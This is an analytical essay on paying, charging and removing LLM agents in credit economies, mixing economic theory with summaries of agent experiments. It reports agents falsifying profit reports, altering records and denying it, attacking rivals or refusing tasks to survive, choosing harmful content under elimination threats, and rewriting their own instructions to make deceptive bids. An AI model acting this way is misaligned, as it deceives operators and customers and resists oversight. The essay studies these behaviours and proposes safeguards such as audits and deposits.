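A language-model agent's effort consists mostly of the tokens it uses to do things like run a test, reread a source or check an answer before sending it. Suppose that in the running example a check costs 30 credits and raises an agent's accuracy from 70% to 90%. The check then adds 100 credits to the agent's average income per round, more than three times its cost. However, an agent has no use for credits except to keep running, so unless its instructions tell it to collect them, credits can influence its behaviour only if it acts to avoid running out.

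Economists worked out the theory for people whose effort an employer cannot observe. In the 1980s, Roy Radner analysed what he called bankruptcy schemes, in which the employer pays a steady wage and keeps an account for the worker that starts with a reserve. Each period, the employer adds the value of the worker's output, subtracts a fixed target, and dismisses the worker if the account is empty. A worker who slacks off drains the account and loses future wages. If workers care almost as much about future wages as about present ones, the employer can set a reserve large enough that a diligent worker rarely loses the job through bad luck, while slacking still leaves a worker worse off.

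In 2006, Peter DeMarzo and Yuliy Sannikov studied a manager who can secretly divert a firm's cash. In their model, the best contract can combine a credit line with ordinary debt and shares. The firm draws on the line to cover losses and repays it from profits. Once the firm has repaid the line, the manager can take dividends. If the firm exhausts the line, the investors shut it down. The shutdown is wasteful, because the firm's prospects are as good as they were at the start. The investors still have to go through with it, because a manager who expected a rescue could divert cash safely.

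If agents respond to the threat of removal, reliably rescuing them weakens that threat. This is a reason against lending to an agent that is one step from finishing a report, even though the loan makes sense at the time.

The threat also weakens as an agent's balance grows. In the running example, an agent with 90% accuracy and 1,000 credits has a 2% chance of eventual ruin if its next answer is right and a 9% chance if it is wrong. At 2,000 credits, the chances are about 0.1% and 0.4%, so a mistake adds only a third of a percentage point to the risk, compared with seven points at 1,000 credits. DeMarzo and Sannikov's manager keeps trying at high balances to earn dividends, but a language model has nothing comparable to spend its surplus on.

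### Agents that had the rule and went insolvent

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, ran 540 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew materials from a shared stock for eight periods, and each agent could take up to 36 units per period. A third of the agents, 60 per model, could continue only if they took enough. Each started with a reserve of 50 units, which grew by the amount the agent took and shrank by an operating cost of 20 per period. The software showed these agents their reserves every period and permanently removed any agent whose reserve reached zero.

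An agent that took 20 units every period would have kept its reserve at 50, and an average of just over 13.75 units was enough to last the whole game. Yet 13 of the 60 Claude agents (22%), 15 of the Llama agents (25%) and 19 of the Nova agents (32%) went insolvent. They could have survived by taking more without hurting any other agent, because the software granted every request in full and the stock could never collapse.

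The agents were told that they shared a stock that could run out, and those that failed took the least from it, averaging 11.7 to 13.4 units compared with 16.0 to 17.7 for the survivors. Even under the rules as described, they did not have to choose between themselves and the group. When four scripted agents each took 13.75 units every period, 75 units remained at the end.

The removal rule did affect behaviour. After the game, the surviving agents stated how much they would take depending on how much the others took. When the others took little, Llama agents without a reserve to maintain said they would take 30 units or more, while those with one said about 18. The Nova agents' answers shifted in the same direction, and the Claude agents' answers did not change. Agents may have aimed for a figure near the survival requirement, which would leave them little room for error.

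Downes and colleagues list several limits. No agent's choice affected another's outcome, so the experiment tests sensitivity to lasting consequences, not cooperation. The removal condition also introduced four things at once: the arithmetic of the reserve, a balance that carried over, a report of that balance, and removal itself. They did not run a control in which agents see the same reserve but stay in the game when it reaches zero, so the effect of removal cannot be separated from the effects of the other three. Only survivors received the questionnaire, and every agent in a condition had the same prompt. The insolvencies show that agents given a survival rule may still fail to satisfy it, but the experiment does not establish why.

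Agents in *The Energy Society* used about as many tokens when prices were higher, even though their prompts gave the cost per token and named survival as the main motive. Hansen and colleagues ran the same five small models under two price rules, one of which charged the largest model three times as much per token as the other did. When agents were competing, that model's reported spending works out at about 10,000 tokens per round under both rules, and the other models' use differed by about 5% at most. The two larger models ran out of energy in all five runs under the expensive rule and in none under the cheap one. These models have only 4 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might economise more.

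### Whether agents act as if continuing matters

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models as agents in a grid world without giving them a goal. The world is based on Sugarscape, an older simulation in which simple programs gather food. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can share energy, or they can attack another agent, which kills it and transfers its energy to the attacker.

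In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had six trials, which would make 83.3% five trials in six. The prompt also included a statement that attacking would bring the agents energy, and its request for their "thoughts and feelings" encourages a human-like story about danger.

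A second test put survival in conflict with a task, which was to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models set off for the treasure every time. When the route crossed a poison zone, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku set off in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still set off every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation. But the prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would die soon, so some agents may have turned back because it looked impossible to reach the treasure alive.

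Agents may also sacrifice their own survival if they are told to prioritise another goal. Hansen and colleagues told agents in some groups to maximise their own energy and agents in other groups to maximise the group's total. Under the first instruction, with the high token prices, no agent donated anything. Under the second, one of the small models spent 29% of its actions on donations and shut down in two of the five runs, though it never shut down when competing. Almost all donations went to the two larger models, which used energy least efficiently. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will protect its balance, since this depends on the model and the goal in its prompt.

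### When honest work cannot save the agent

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a company's accounts and reports its profit each year. The agent was told in its instructions that repeated losses would lead to its dismissal and that its work might not be fully monitored. The accounts showed two profitable years followed by three years of losses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.5 and a large Qwen3 model each did the job five times.

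In all 20 runs, the agent reported the profitable years correctly. It reported a false profit in seven runs for the first year of losses, ten for the second and 14 for the third. In many of these cases, it also altered the underlying records. When Lu and colleagues asked about the changes, three of the four models denied them even when shown evidence.

The agent controlled only the report, not the company's profit, so only a false report could help it avoid dismissal. A ledger that fines agents for a provider's outage creates the same problem on a smaller scale. However, comparing good years with bad ones doesn't show whether the agent hid losses because of the threat of dismissal or for other reasons, and the hint about weak monitoring may have encouraged the false reports.

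Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 short scenarios, each with a safe option that might lead to the model's shutdown and a risky one that would preserve it. The model had to write one set of thoughts for users and another that would stay hidden, and make a choice in each. In the hidden thoughts, the share of risky choices ranged from almost zero to 92.7%. GPT-5 Chat had the highest share, but it chose the risky option only 0.9% of the time in the thoughts meant for users. Several of the models with the lowest shares refused to answer most of the questions. These rates are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in ordinary work, because asking a model to invent hidden thoughts practically asks it to make them differ from its public ones.

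### When cheating does not pay

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could do better by behaving well. Ten models chose memes to post in online communities and earned points, called karma, for popularity. Some of the memes were abusive or false, and the prompt included a warning that harmful posts might be taken down. In the survival condition, an agent that missed a karma target would have to leave the simulation.

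Under this threat, the share of harmful choices rose in all ten models, by 14.8 percentage points on average. Yet harmful memes earned half as much on average as equally popular good ones, because the software took down 30% of them and charged a penalty. Return on investment fell for six models under the threat and rose for four. The label "harmful" is broad, however. Sakib and colleagues checked 380 such choices by hand and judged 152 of the memes genuinely harmful and the rest merely edgy.

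The threat of elimination seems to push these models towards the riskier option even when someone else faces it. When three of them advised a client under the same pressure, they recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often than they had chosen them when playing for themselves. This result counts against self-preservation as the explanation.

When Sakib and colleagues raised the stated chance of a takedown from 30% to 50%, agents did not make fewer harmful choices. They also report that agents chose a harmful meme in 63.3% of rounds that followed a takedown, compared with 34.5% of rounds that did not. This second result is weaker evidence that penalties fail to deter agents, because the models that post the most harmful memes also have the most takedowns.

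Agents do not always harm a rival when it is cheap to do so. In one version of *The Energy Society*, an agent could pay 10 units to cancel the reward for a job that others might be attempting. Hansen and colleagues recorded only four cases of this sabotage across all their runs, all by the same model when it was competing.

### How far the wording drives the results

The table compares results before and after changes to the prompt.

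| Study and change | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami: call the world a "simulation game" | GPT-4o | Attacks | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| The same change | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Lu and colleagues: stress the mission and the finality of shutdown | Qwen3-8B | Risky choices | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| The same change | Llama-3.1-8B | Risky choices | 4.1% | 9.9% |
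| Lu and colleagues: ask for one choice, with no hidden thoughts | Llama-3.1-8B | Risky choices | 45.9% | 4.1% |
| Sakib and colleagues: add an elimination rule in calm language | Three models | Harmful choices | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| Sakib and colleagues: make the language aggressive | Three models | Harmful choices | 38.4% | 40.4% |

The first comparison is the best known but also the least certain. If each rate comes from six trials and the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time.

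The results for Llama-3.1-8B come from 1,000 scenarios, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same model chose the risky option about 11 times as often when it had to write hidden thoughts. The text that raised Qwen3-8B's rate described the model after a shutdown as an inactive, useless entity. An operator can explain a removal rule without writing anything like that.

Only Sakib and colleagues tested the elimination rule separately from the language around it. They varied the karma target, the elimination rule and the tone independently, keeping the events and their order the same. Threatening language alone, a demand for more karma and a higher target each changed harmful choices by three points or less, which chance could explain. The elimination rule increased harmful choices by 9.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 17.3. An earlier, less controlled test on the same three models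 found a 20-point increase, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Plain wording therefore removes one cause of bad behaviour but probably doesn't prevent all of it. An operator can state the balance, the charges and the threshold without mentioning death. It is riskier to tell an agent that is nearly out of credits to look for any source of revenue, as *Automaton* does.

### A gamble near ruin

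A low balance can also give an agent a reason to take bets that are bad for the operator. Suppose an agent has 50 credits left and can take a job with a 30% chance of gaining 300 credits and a 70% chance of losing 200. For the operator, who covers any loss the agent can't pay, the average result is

0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 200 = −50

The agent can lose only the 50 credits it has, so for the agent the average is

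0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 50 = +55

The difference of 105 credits is the operator's expected payment, since it has a 70% chance of having to pay the remaining 150. Economists call the agent's protection from this loss limited liability. A richer agent bears more of the loss itself.

| Agent's balance | Average result for the agent | Average result for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +55 | −50 |
| 100 | +20 | −50 |
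| 150 | −15 | −50 |
| 200 or more | −50 | −50 |

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) formally model an agent that must stop when its balance runs out. The agent can't lose more than its balance *b*, so a result *R* changes the balance by the larger of *R* and −*b*. Their example is an AI assistant whose user leaves once satisfaction, measured in points, falls to zero. A moderately detailed answer gains 10 points with 90% probability and otherwise loses 20, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 points with 95% probability and otherwise loses 100, for an average gain of 4.5, so the moderate answer is better. But if the user has 10 points of satisfaction left and only one answer remains, the assistant can lose only 10 points with either answer. The average gain is then 8 for the moderate answer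 and 9 for the very detailed one, so an assistant that maximises its own total gives the very detailed answer.

In the model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the wish to survive discourages gambling, because an agent that runs out of credits also loses its future income. If continuing is worth 200 credits to the agent with 50 credits, a 70% chance of removal means an average loss of 140 credits, more than the 55 it would gain from the bet. It should decline the bet whenever continuing is worth more than about 79 credits. An agent that does good work has more future income to lose, so agents that do poor work have a stronger reason to gamble.

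That caution disappears when the agent can't pay its next charge. If it has 50 credits and owes 60 tomorrow, it will certainly be removed if it declines the bet, but has a 30% chance of continuing if it takes it. High rent can therefore give even a good agent a reason to gamble.

### Whether language models take such bets

A direct test would offer a model the same bet at a high and a low balance, with and without the operator covering any loss beyond that balance, but the available evidence is less direct.

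*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a slot machine that paid three times the stake with 30% probability, so each bet lost 10% of the stake on average. A model started with $100 and could stop at any time. When every bet was $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When models could bet any amount from $5 to $100, between 5% and 72% of games did. Models that could choose their bets increased the share of their balance they staked by an average of 58% after a loss.

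In a further test of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, being able to change the stake after a loss mattered most. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first stake, and in 85% when it could choose a new one every round. When it couldn't change its stake, it usually stopped playing after a loss. In a second betting game, asking the models to set their own profit goals nearly doubled bankruptcies, and they often raised the goals during play. Instructions to maximise expected value reduced the harm from flexible stakes.

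This behaviour resembles gambling near ruin, but the reasoning must be different. The players could not lose more than they had staked, so nobody else covered part of their losses. Every bet was also bad for the player, so a player applying the limited-liability argument would have stopped at once. Lee and colleagues also did not threaten the models with removal, and the models they tested are small or several generations old.

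*MemeEconomy* did include such a threat, and it pushed agents towards harmful memes, which were a gamble. A harmful meme that stayed up earned about 12% more than a good one, because the harmful memes were more popular to begin with, but a takedown turned the gain into a loss. The models may also have overestimated how much edgy memes earn, since they recommended them to clients too.

In *The Energy Society*, the two models that always ran out of energy under competition sat out 10% and 14% of their turns. The other three almost never sat out a turn. That looks more like caution than gambling, although Hansen and colleagues do not report how much energy the two models had left when they sat out.

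### Deposits, delayed pay and audits

Models may take bad bets even when they haven't calculated that someone else will cover the loss, so the safest remedies limit what an agent can do. Before the agent starts a job, the operator can reserve the most the agent could lose on it, just as a gateway reserves the maximum cost of a call. An agent with 50 credits then can't accept a bet that might lose 200, whatever its reasons.

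This protection makes low balances more dangerous for good agents. In the running example, a wrong answer reduces the balance by 400 credits, so an agent with fewer than 400 could not take another question. A newcomer with 90% accuracy and 1,000 credits would have about a 9% chance of eventually getting stuck, compared with a 2.7% chance of ruin under the original rule. The operator can avoid some of these losses by offering agents with low balances smaller jobs with smaller fines.

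A deposit instead changes the agent's incentives. If the agent with 50 credits also has 150 on deposit, and loses both if the bet fails, its average result falls from +55 to −50, the same as the operator's. This only works if the agent acts as if the deposit matters, and the deposit ties up credits the agent could have spent on computation.

An operator can build up a deposit from an agent's earnings by delaying part of its pay. For a report that pays 300 credits, the operator could pay 150 on acceptance and the rest a month later if nobody has found a fault. This suits work whose defects take time to appear. But if the report costs 200 credits to write, an honest agent is 50 credits short until the second payment, and several such reports in a row could bankrupt it unless the operator counts the pay it is owed towards its balance.

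Audits are less of a deterrent to an agent that has little to lose. Suppose an honest report costs 200 credits to write, a fabricated one costs 10, and customers accept both and pay 300. An audit always exposes a fabrication, and the agent then loses the payment and is fined. If the fine is 650 credits, auditing one report in five makes fabrication no more profitable than honest work. An agent with only 40 credits left after fabricating a report can't pay more than 40, so the operator would have to audit 56% of its reports to get the same result. An operator with limited time should therefore audit agents near insolvency most often.

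The calculation assumes that agents respond to expected fines, but the agents in *MemeEconomy* did not. An audit before publication or payment doesn't depend on deterrence, but it does need an accurate auditor. GPT-5.1, as an auditor without special training, caught only a third of harmful choices. Sakib and colleagues trained a much smaller model that reached 97.5% accuracy, but its input included the label that defined a meme as harmful. On two outside collections of memes, its accuracy was about 78% and 58%.

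Checking against records the agent can't change is more reliable where such records exist. In the accounting experiment, the operator could have given the agent read-only access to the accounts and used ordinary software to recalculate the profit.

The operator can also encourage honesty by letting agents turn down work. In the running example, an agent loses credits on average by answering questions it has less than an 80% chance of getting right. If it could pass on those questions without being paid or fined, admitting that it didn't know the answer would leave it with more credits on average than guessing. An agent that passed on every question would still run out of credits paying rent and be removed.

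## What kinds of agents survive selection by insolvency

Removing insolvent agents changes a population even if no agent knows the rules, because the agents that go bankrupt differ from those that survive and get copied. This is selection in the biological sense, which requires agents that differ, copies that resemble their parents, and a rule that removes some kinds of agent more often than others.

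### Selection without incentives

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market whose agents could not respond to incentives. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. All twenty ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

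One version of the market used the rules of the running example, including the fine for wrong answers. Another kept the endowment and the pay but replaced the fine with a charge of one credit for every token an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the software picked one of the five agents with the highest profit per round and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" for a new agent, which started with 1,000 credits. The model was not given the rules either. *Economy of Minds* instead rewrote the bankrupt agents' own prompts to correct what had gone wrong.

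Rewriting can change a population without any selection, for instance if the model tends to add advice to every prompt. A neutral version without credits measured this effect. In each round, it replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
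|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the last round, agents that paid for tokens were significantly less accurate than neutral agents and used significantly fewer tokens. Agents that faced fines were significantly more accurate than neutral agents, but their higher token use could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

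The neutral agents' improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), but it was large. Rewriting alone may produce more careful prompts, in which case up to half of the 57-point improvement under fines was not due to selection. Differences in question difficulty may also have contributed, since the first and last rounds each used only ten questions, one per run. Comparisons between the three versions are not affected, because all three used the same questions.

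At the start, agents lost credits at about the same rate in both markets. An agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 credits a round under the fines, and an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 under the token charge, so the endowment lasted about five rounds in both. By the last round, the fined agents were gaining an average of about 70 credits each. The agents that paid for tokens were still losing 60, because they needed to write fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit. These agents had not fully adapted, and about two went bankrupt per round over the whole run.

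### Why accuracy fell when only tokens cost credits

Removing agents that wrote a lot also removed the agents that calculated carefully. Token use and accuracy were correlated traits, meaning that they changed together because they had a common cause. A language model does long multiplication more accurately if it writes out the steps, and Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so any written working had to appear in the agent's reply. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral version, so selection did not create it.

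Under fines, the surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". Under the token charge, one surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and others banned any explanation or working.

An operator could have predicted this correlation, but others are harder to foresee. Pilgrim and colleagues mention models that behaved badly on unrelated tasks after other researchers trained them to write insecure code.

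The experiment does not show that charging for tokens ruins quality by itself. The market with the token charge paid 100 credits for right and wrong answers alike, so agents earned nothing extra for accuracy. No version both charged for tokens and tied an agent's credits to its accuracy. A rough calculation suggests what might happen if an operator charged one credit per token and paid only for right answers. It compares a careful agent, with the final averages from the market with fines (94% accuracy and 443 tokens), to a terse agent, with the final averages from the market with the token charge (10% accuracy and 160 tokens).

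| Pay for a right answer | Careful agent's average gain per round | Terse agent's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −161 | −130 |
| 400 | −67 | −120 |
| 500 | +27 | −110 |

The careful agent does better than the terse one when a right answer pays more than about 337 credits, and it makes a profit when a right answer pays more than about 471. An operator can therefore charge for tokens and still get accurate work if it can recognise right answers and pays enough for them. If nobody checks the answers, the operator cannot pay more for right ones, and the charge favours terse agents.

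### Loss of lineages

Each run began with 20 agents, and Pilgrim and colleagues traced which of them were still running or had descendants in the last round.

| Version | Agents replaced per round | Founding lineages left | Share of agents in the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 0.74 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 1.99 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 2 | 6.7 | 32% |

Random replacement eliminated about two-thirds of the lineages, so an operator should expect to lose some variety under any rule. The token charge eliminated far more lineages, although it replaced agents at almost the same rate. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral version. The fines left fewer lineages than random replacement, even though they removed fewer agents.

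Agents descended from one ancestor are likely to share its weaknesses. If customers of the silent calculators started checking the answers, the operator might have no careful agent left to copy. It would have to wait for random rewriting to produce one, or return to saved prompts.

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) analyses an extreme case of this danger. In every period, each firm chooses between two technologies, A and B, and the market eliminates the firms that chose the worse one. A is more likely to be better, so always choosing A gives a firm the best chance of surviving. But firms that always choose A all fail the first time B is better. If A is better 95% of the time, the chance that any of them are left after 20 periods is 36%, and it keeps falling towards zero. When firms choose at random, some of them choose the better technology each period and survive.

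This depends on an infinite number of firms. A firm choosing by coin toss would have about a one in a million chance of lasting 20 periods, so 20 such firms would soon disappear. But a credit economy can refill its population with copies of the survivors, so a mixed population could recover from each loss as long as one agent had chosen correctly. An operator can preserve that mixture by reserving places for several lineages, although some of their agents will earn less under present conditions.

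### When one agent ends up with all the credits

Selection can also concentrate credits in one agent while the others are still running. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) studied this in a pre-registered experiment, with predictions made public before the runs began. Three agents running Claude Opus 4.8 bet on which of eight states a simulated world was in. Each had a sensor that reported the same yes-or-no fact about the state. One sensor was always right, one was wrong 10% of the time, and one was wrong 25% of the time. All bets went into a pool, which the agents split in proportion to how much each had bet on the true state.

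After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect sensor held at least 99.9% of the credits in all five runs. Such an outcome does not require reckless betting by the others. Suppose each agent divides its credits according to its beliefs. When the 10%-error sensor is right, its agent has put 90% of its credits on states that fit the fact, while the best-informed agent has put 100% there. The best-informed agent's wealth relative to its rival's therefore grows by a factor of 1/0.9. When the sensor is wrong, the factor is 1/0.1, or ten. The average logarithm of the factor is

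0.9 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(10) ≈ 0.325

At that rate, the credits of two agents that start out equal reach a ratio of 1,000 to 1 after about 21 rounds. The difference in information between the two sensors is also 0.325, measured in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Using the probabilities that agents stated in a separate test, Qian found that differences in growth matched differences in information to within 0.046 nats. They match automatically when agents state the correct probabilities, so the comparison mainly tests how well the model judged those probabilities.

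As one agent's share approaches 100%, the betting odds come to reflect its beliefs alone. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) derives a similar result for financial markets, where a single investor survives in the long run and interest rates eventually behave as if nobody else had ever traded. Such concentration prevents an operator from using prices to collect what different agents know. In an auction for compute, the richest agent could also outbid agents that would put the compute to better use.

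Concentration also delays correction if the richest agent gets worse. Suppose the perfect sensor starts to be wrong 25% of the time, and its agent adjusts its bets accordingly. A rival with the 10%-error sensor and 0.1% of the credits would need about 29 rounds to have as many credits as that agent, and a rival with no credits would never catch up.

Qian's market had only three agents and allowed no newcomers, and each agent could gain only what the others lost. If the operator buys the work, several agents can prosper at once, as twenty accurate agents could in the market with fines. The danger is greatest where agents compete for a fixed pool of credits.

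### Whether survivors are the best producers

In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profits, because firms that behave otherwise lose resources and tend to disappear. Dutta and Radner (1999) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, its owner can withdraw money, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. They define profit as the expected total of the owner's withdrawals, with later withdrawals counting for less.

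Money left in the firm protects it against failure but delays the owner's income. Each extra dollar adds less protection than the last, so an owner who maximises profit withdraws everything above a certain level. Because the firm's capital never grows beyond that level, a run of losses is certain to use it up eventually and cause the firm to fail.

A firm that steadily pays out less than it earns may survive forever. Its chance of ruin follows the smooth formula, with the payout subtracted from the mean gain. If the owner of a 90% accurate agent in the running example withdraws 25 credits a round from a starting balance of 1,000, the formula gives the agent an 89% chance of surviving forever. If the owner instead withdraws everything above 1,000 credits, the agent's balance is effectively capped and it lasts 247 rounds on average. By then its owner will have collected about 13,500 credits.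 An agent whose owner never withdraws anything has a 97% chance of surviving forever. After thousands of rounds, the survivors would mostly be agents whose owners had left plenty of credits in their balances, whether or not those agents had produced the most for their owners.

The result assumes that every line of business carries some risk, that returns on additional capital diminish, and that raising new money after a failure is expensive or impossible. It also assumes that investors will fund firms that don't maximise profits. Dutta and Radner argue that they will if firms differ enough in productivity, because a very productive firm can offer investors the going return and still keep some earnings as a reserve. If new firms keep arriving, firms that can last forever accumulate, and profit maximisers' share of the total shrinks towards zero.

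The conclusion does not hold if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, since investors would then fund only firms that maximise profits. This is hardly ever possible with companies, but an operator can copy an agent's prompt in seconds. If the operator replaces each bankrupt agent with a copy of the best earner, a productive type of agent can persist even though every agent of that type eventually goes bankrupt.

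The conclusion also depends on defining profit as withdrawals. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter defined it as earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that a fully rational version of their model would select profit maximisers. Most credit economies fit the earnings definition better, because agents keep what they earn. The withdrawal argument is relevant when credits regularly leave an agent's balance, including when the agent spends them on quality that nobody pays for. Suppose the agent with 90% accuracy spends 25 credits a round making its answers clearer, which customers like but the operator does not reward. By the same formula, its chance of ruin rises from 1.2% to 11%.

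### Replies to Dutta and Radner

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modeled firms that face no random shocks and grow only by reinvesting their earnings. If owners are equally patient, firms with consistently higher returns drive out the rest. If owners differ in patience, survival depends on the return multiplied by the owner's discount factor (the value today of a dollar next period). A firm that turns a dollar into $1.05 for an owner with a discount factor of 0.99 scores 1.04. Because its owner reinvests more, it would outlast a more productive firm that turns a dollar into $1.08 for an owner with a factor of 0.95, which scores 1.03.

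Even when only profit maximisers are left, the economy may use its resources badly. As the most profitable firms expand, the prices of their products fall, and other firms become more profitable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, this cycle never settles. Similarly, the most profitable specialist agents could multiply until there was too little work for them, while the operator ran short of other kinds.

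Outside money weakens selection further. Investors with mistaken expectations can keep an unprofitable firm in business indefinitely, much as somebody's daily payments kept the agent samiopenlife running. Blume and Easley acknowledge that, under uncertainty, the rules that maximise a firm's chance of survival differ from those that maximise its expected profit. They conjecture that selection favours the rules with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, which penalises large losses more heavily than an ordinary average does.

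Survivors may also be the agents that do the most damage to others. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can outlast profit maximisers by doing something that costs it money but costs its competitors more. An agent that spent 10 credits to make its only rival lose 50 would be poorer, but it might be the one to survive if the operator had work for only one agent.

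### Deceptive bids

An agent's income may depend on what it promises as well as what it delivers. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed in pairs for 50 invented contracts. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the agents' public statements alone. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the profiles, counted the false claims.

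After a bidding session, an agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions once. The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before | Contracts won, after | Turns with deception, before | Turns with deception, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
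| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

After revising their own instructions, all six models became more deceptive and won more often, although their real abilities had not changed. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes self-revising agents towards deception. But the models had already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision, so lying alone had not won them many contracts. The revised instructions may also have improved the bids in honest ways, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

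Agents told to revise their instructions towards honesty could also win, and Gemini won every contract. But after this revision, the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision, though they made these claims in fewer turns. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of partly dishonest agent and does not show how a truthful one would have done. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, agents that Qwen had revised towards deception won every contract, while those revised towards honesty won 67%, or about three fewer contracts.

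No agent in this experiment went bankrupt or left descendants, so the changes came from the agents revising themselves, not from selection. The client chose between promises and no agent had to do the work, so the results still suggest what selection might favour if winning a contract were enough to get paid.

Paying agents only for acceptable work, rather than when they win a contract, can reverse a deceptive agent's advantage. Suppose a job pays 300 credits and costs 100 to carry out. An honest agent wins 20% of its bids and delivers acceptable work on 90% of the jobs it wins. A deceptive agent wins 50% but delivers acceptable work on only 30%. If the customer pays when it awards the contract, the honest agent gains an average of 40 credits per bid and the deceptive one gains 100. If the customer pays only for acceptable work, the honest agent gains 34 and the deceptive one loses 5. Paying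 this way again protects the customer only if it can tell good work from bad.

### Judging a system by its survivors

An operator that looks only at its surviving agents will overestimate how good its agents are, because the ones with the worst results are missing. This error, called survivorship bias, occurs even when all the agents are equally good.

Suppose 100 agents in the running example all have 70% accuracy. After 20 rounds, about 42 of them are left on average. The survivors have answered about 79% of their questions correctly, close to the break-even point of 80%, and hold about 900 credits each. Their underlying accuracy is still 70%, so they will keep losing an average of 50 credits a round, even though their records look like those of agents that nearly cover their costs.

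Qian observed that luck can leave identical agents with different wealth. Two copies of the same model received the same signals in a betting market and were predicted to end up with nearly equal wealth, but they did so in only two of the four runs that could be scored. The copies sometimes placed different bets by chance, and a copy that bet all its credits on the wrong outcome lost them and could not return. An operator who saw only the final balances might conclude that the surviving copy was better and reuse its prompt, to no benefit.

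Testing the survivors on new questions removes the bias caused by luck in their past records. The last-round figures from Pilgrim and colleagues largely avoid this bias because they cover every agent's answer to a new question, including the answers of recent replacements. In the example with 100 agents, the survivors would answer about 70% of a new set of questions correctly.

Testing the survivors on new questions does not measure the cost of finding them. If half of newcomers have 90% accuracy and half have 70%, nearly all the agents left after several hundred rounds will have 90% accuracy, and they will do well on new questions too. But the next batch of newcomers will still average 80%, and about half will use up their endowments before the operator removes them. To judge the whole system, the operator must divide the value of all accepted work by the cost of every agent it created,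 including those it removed.
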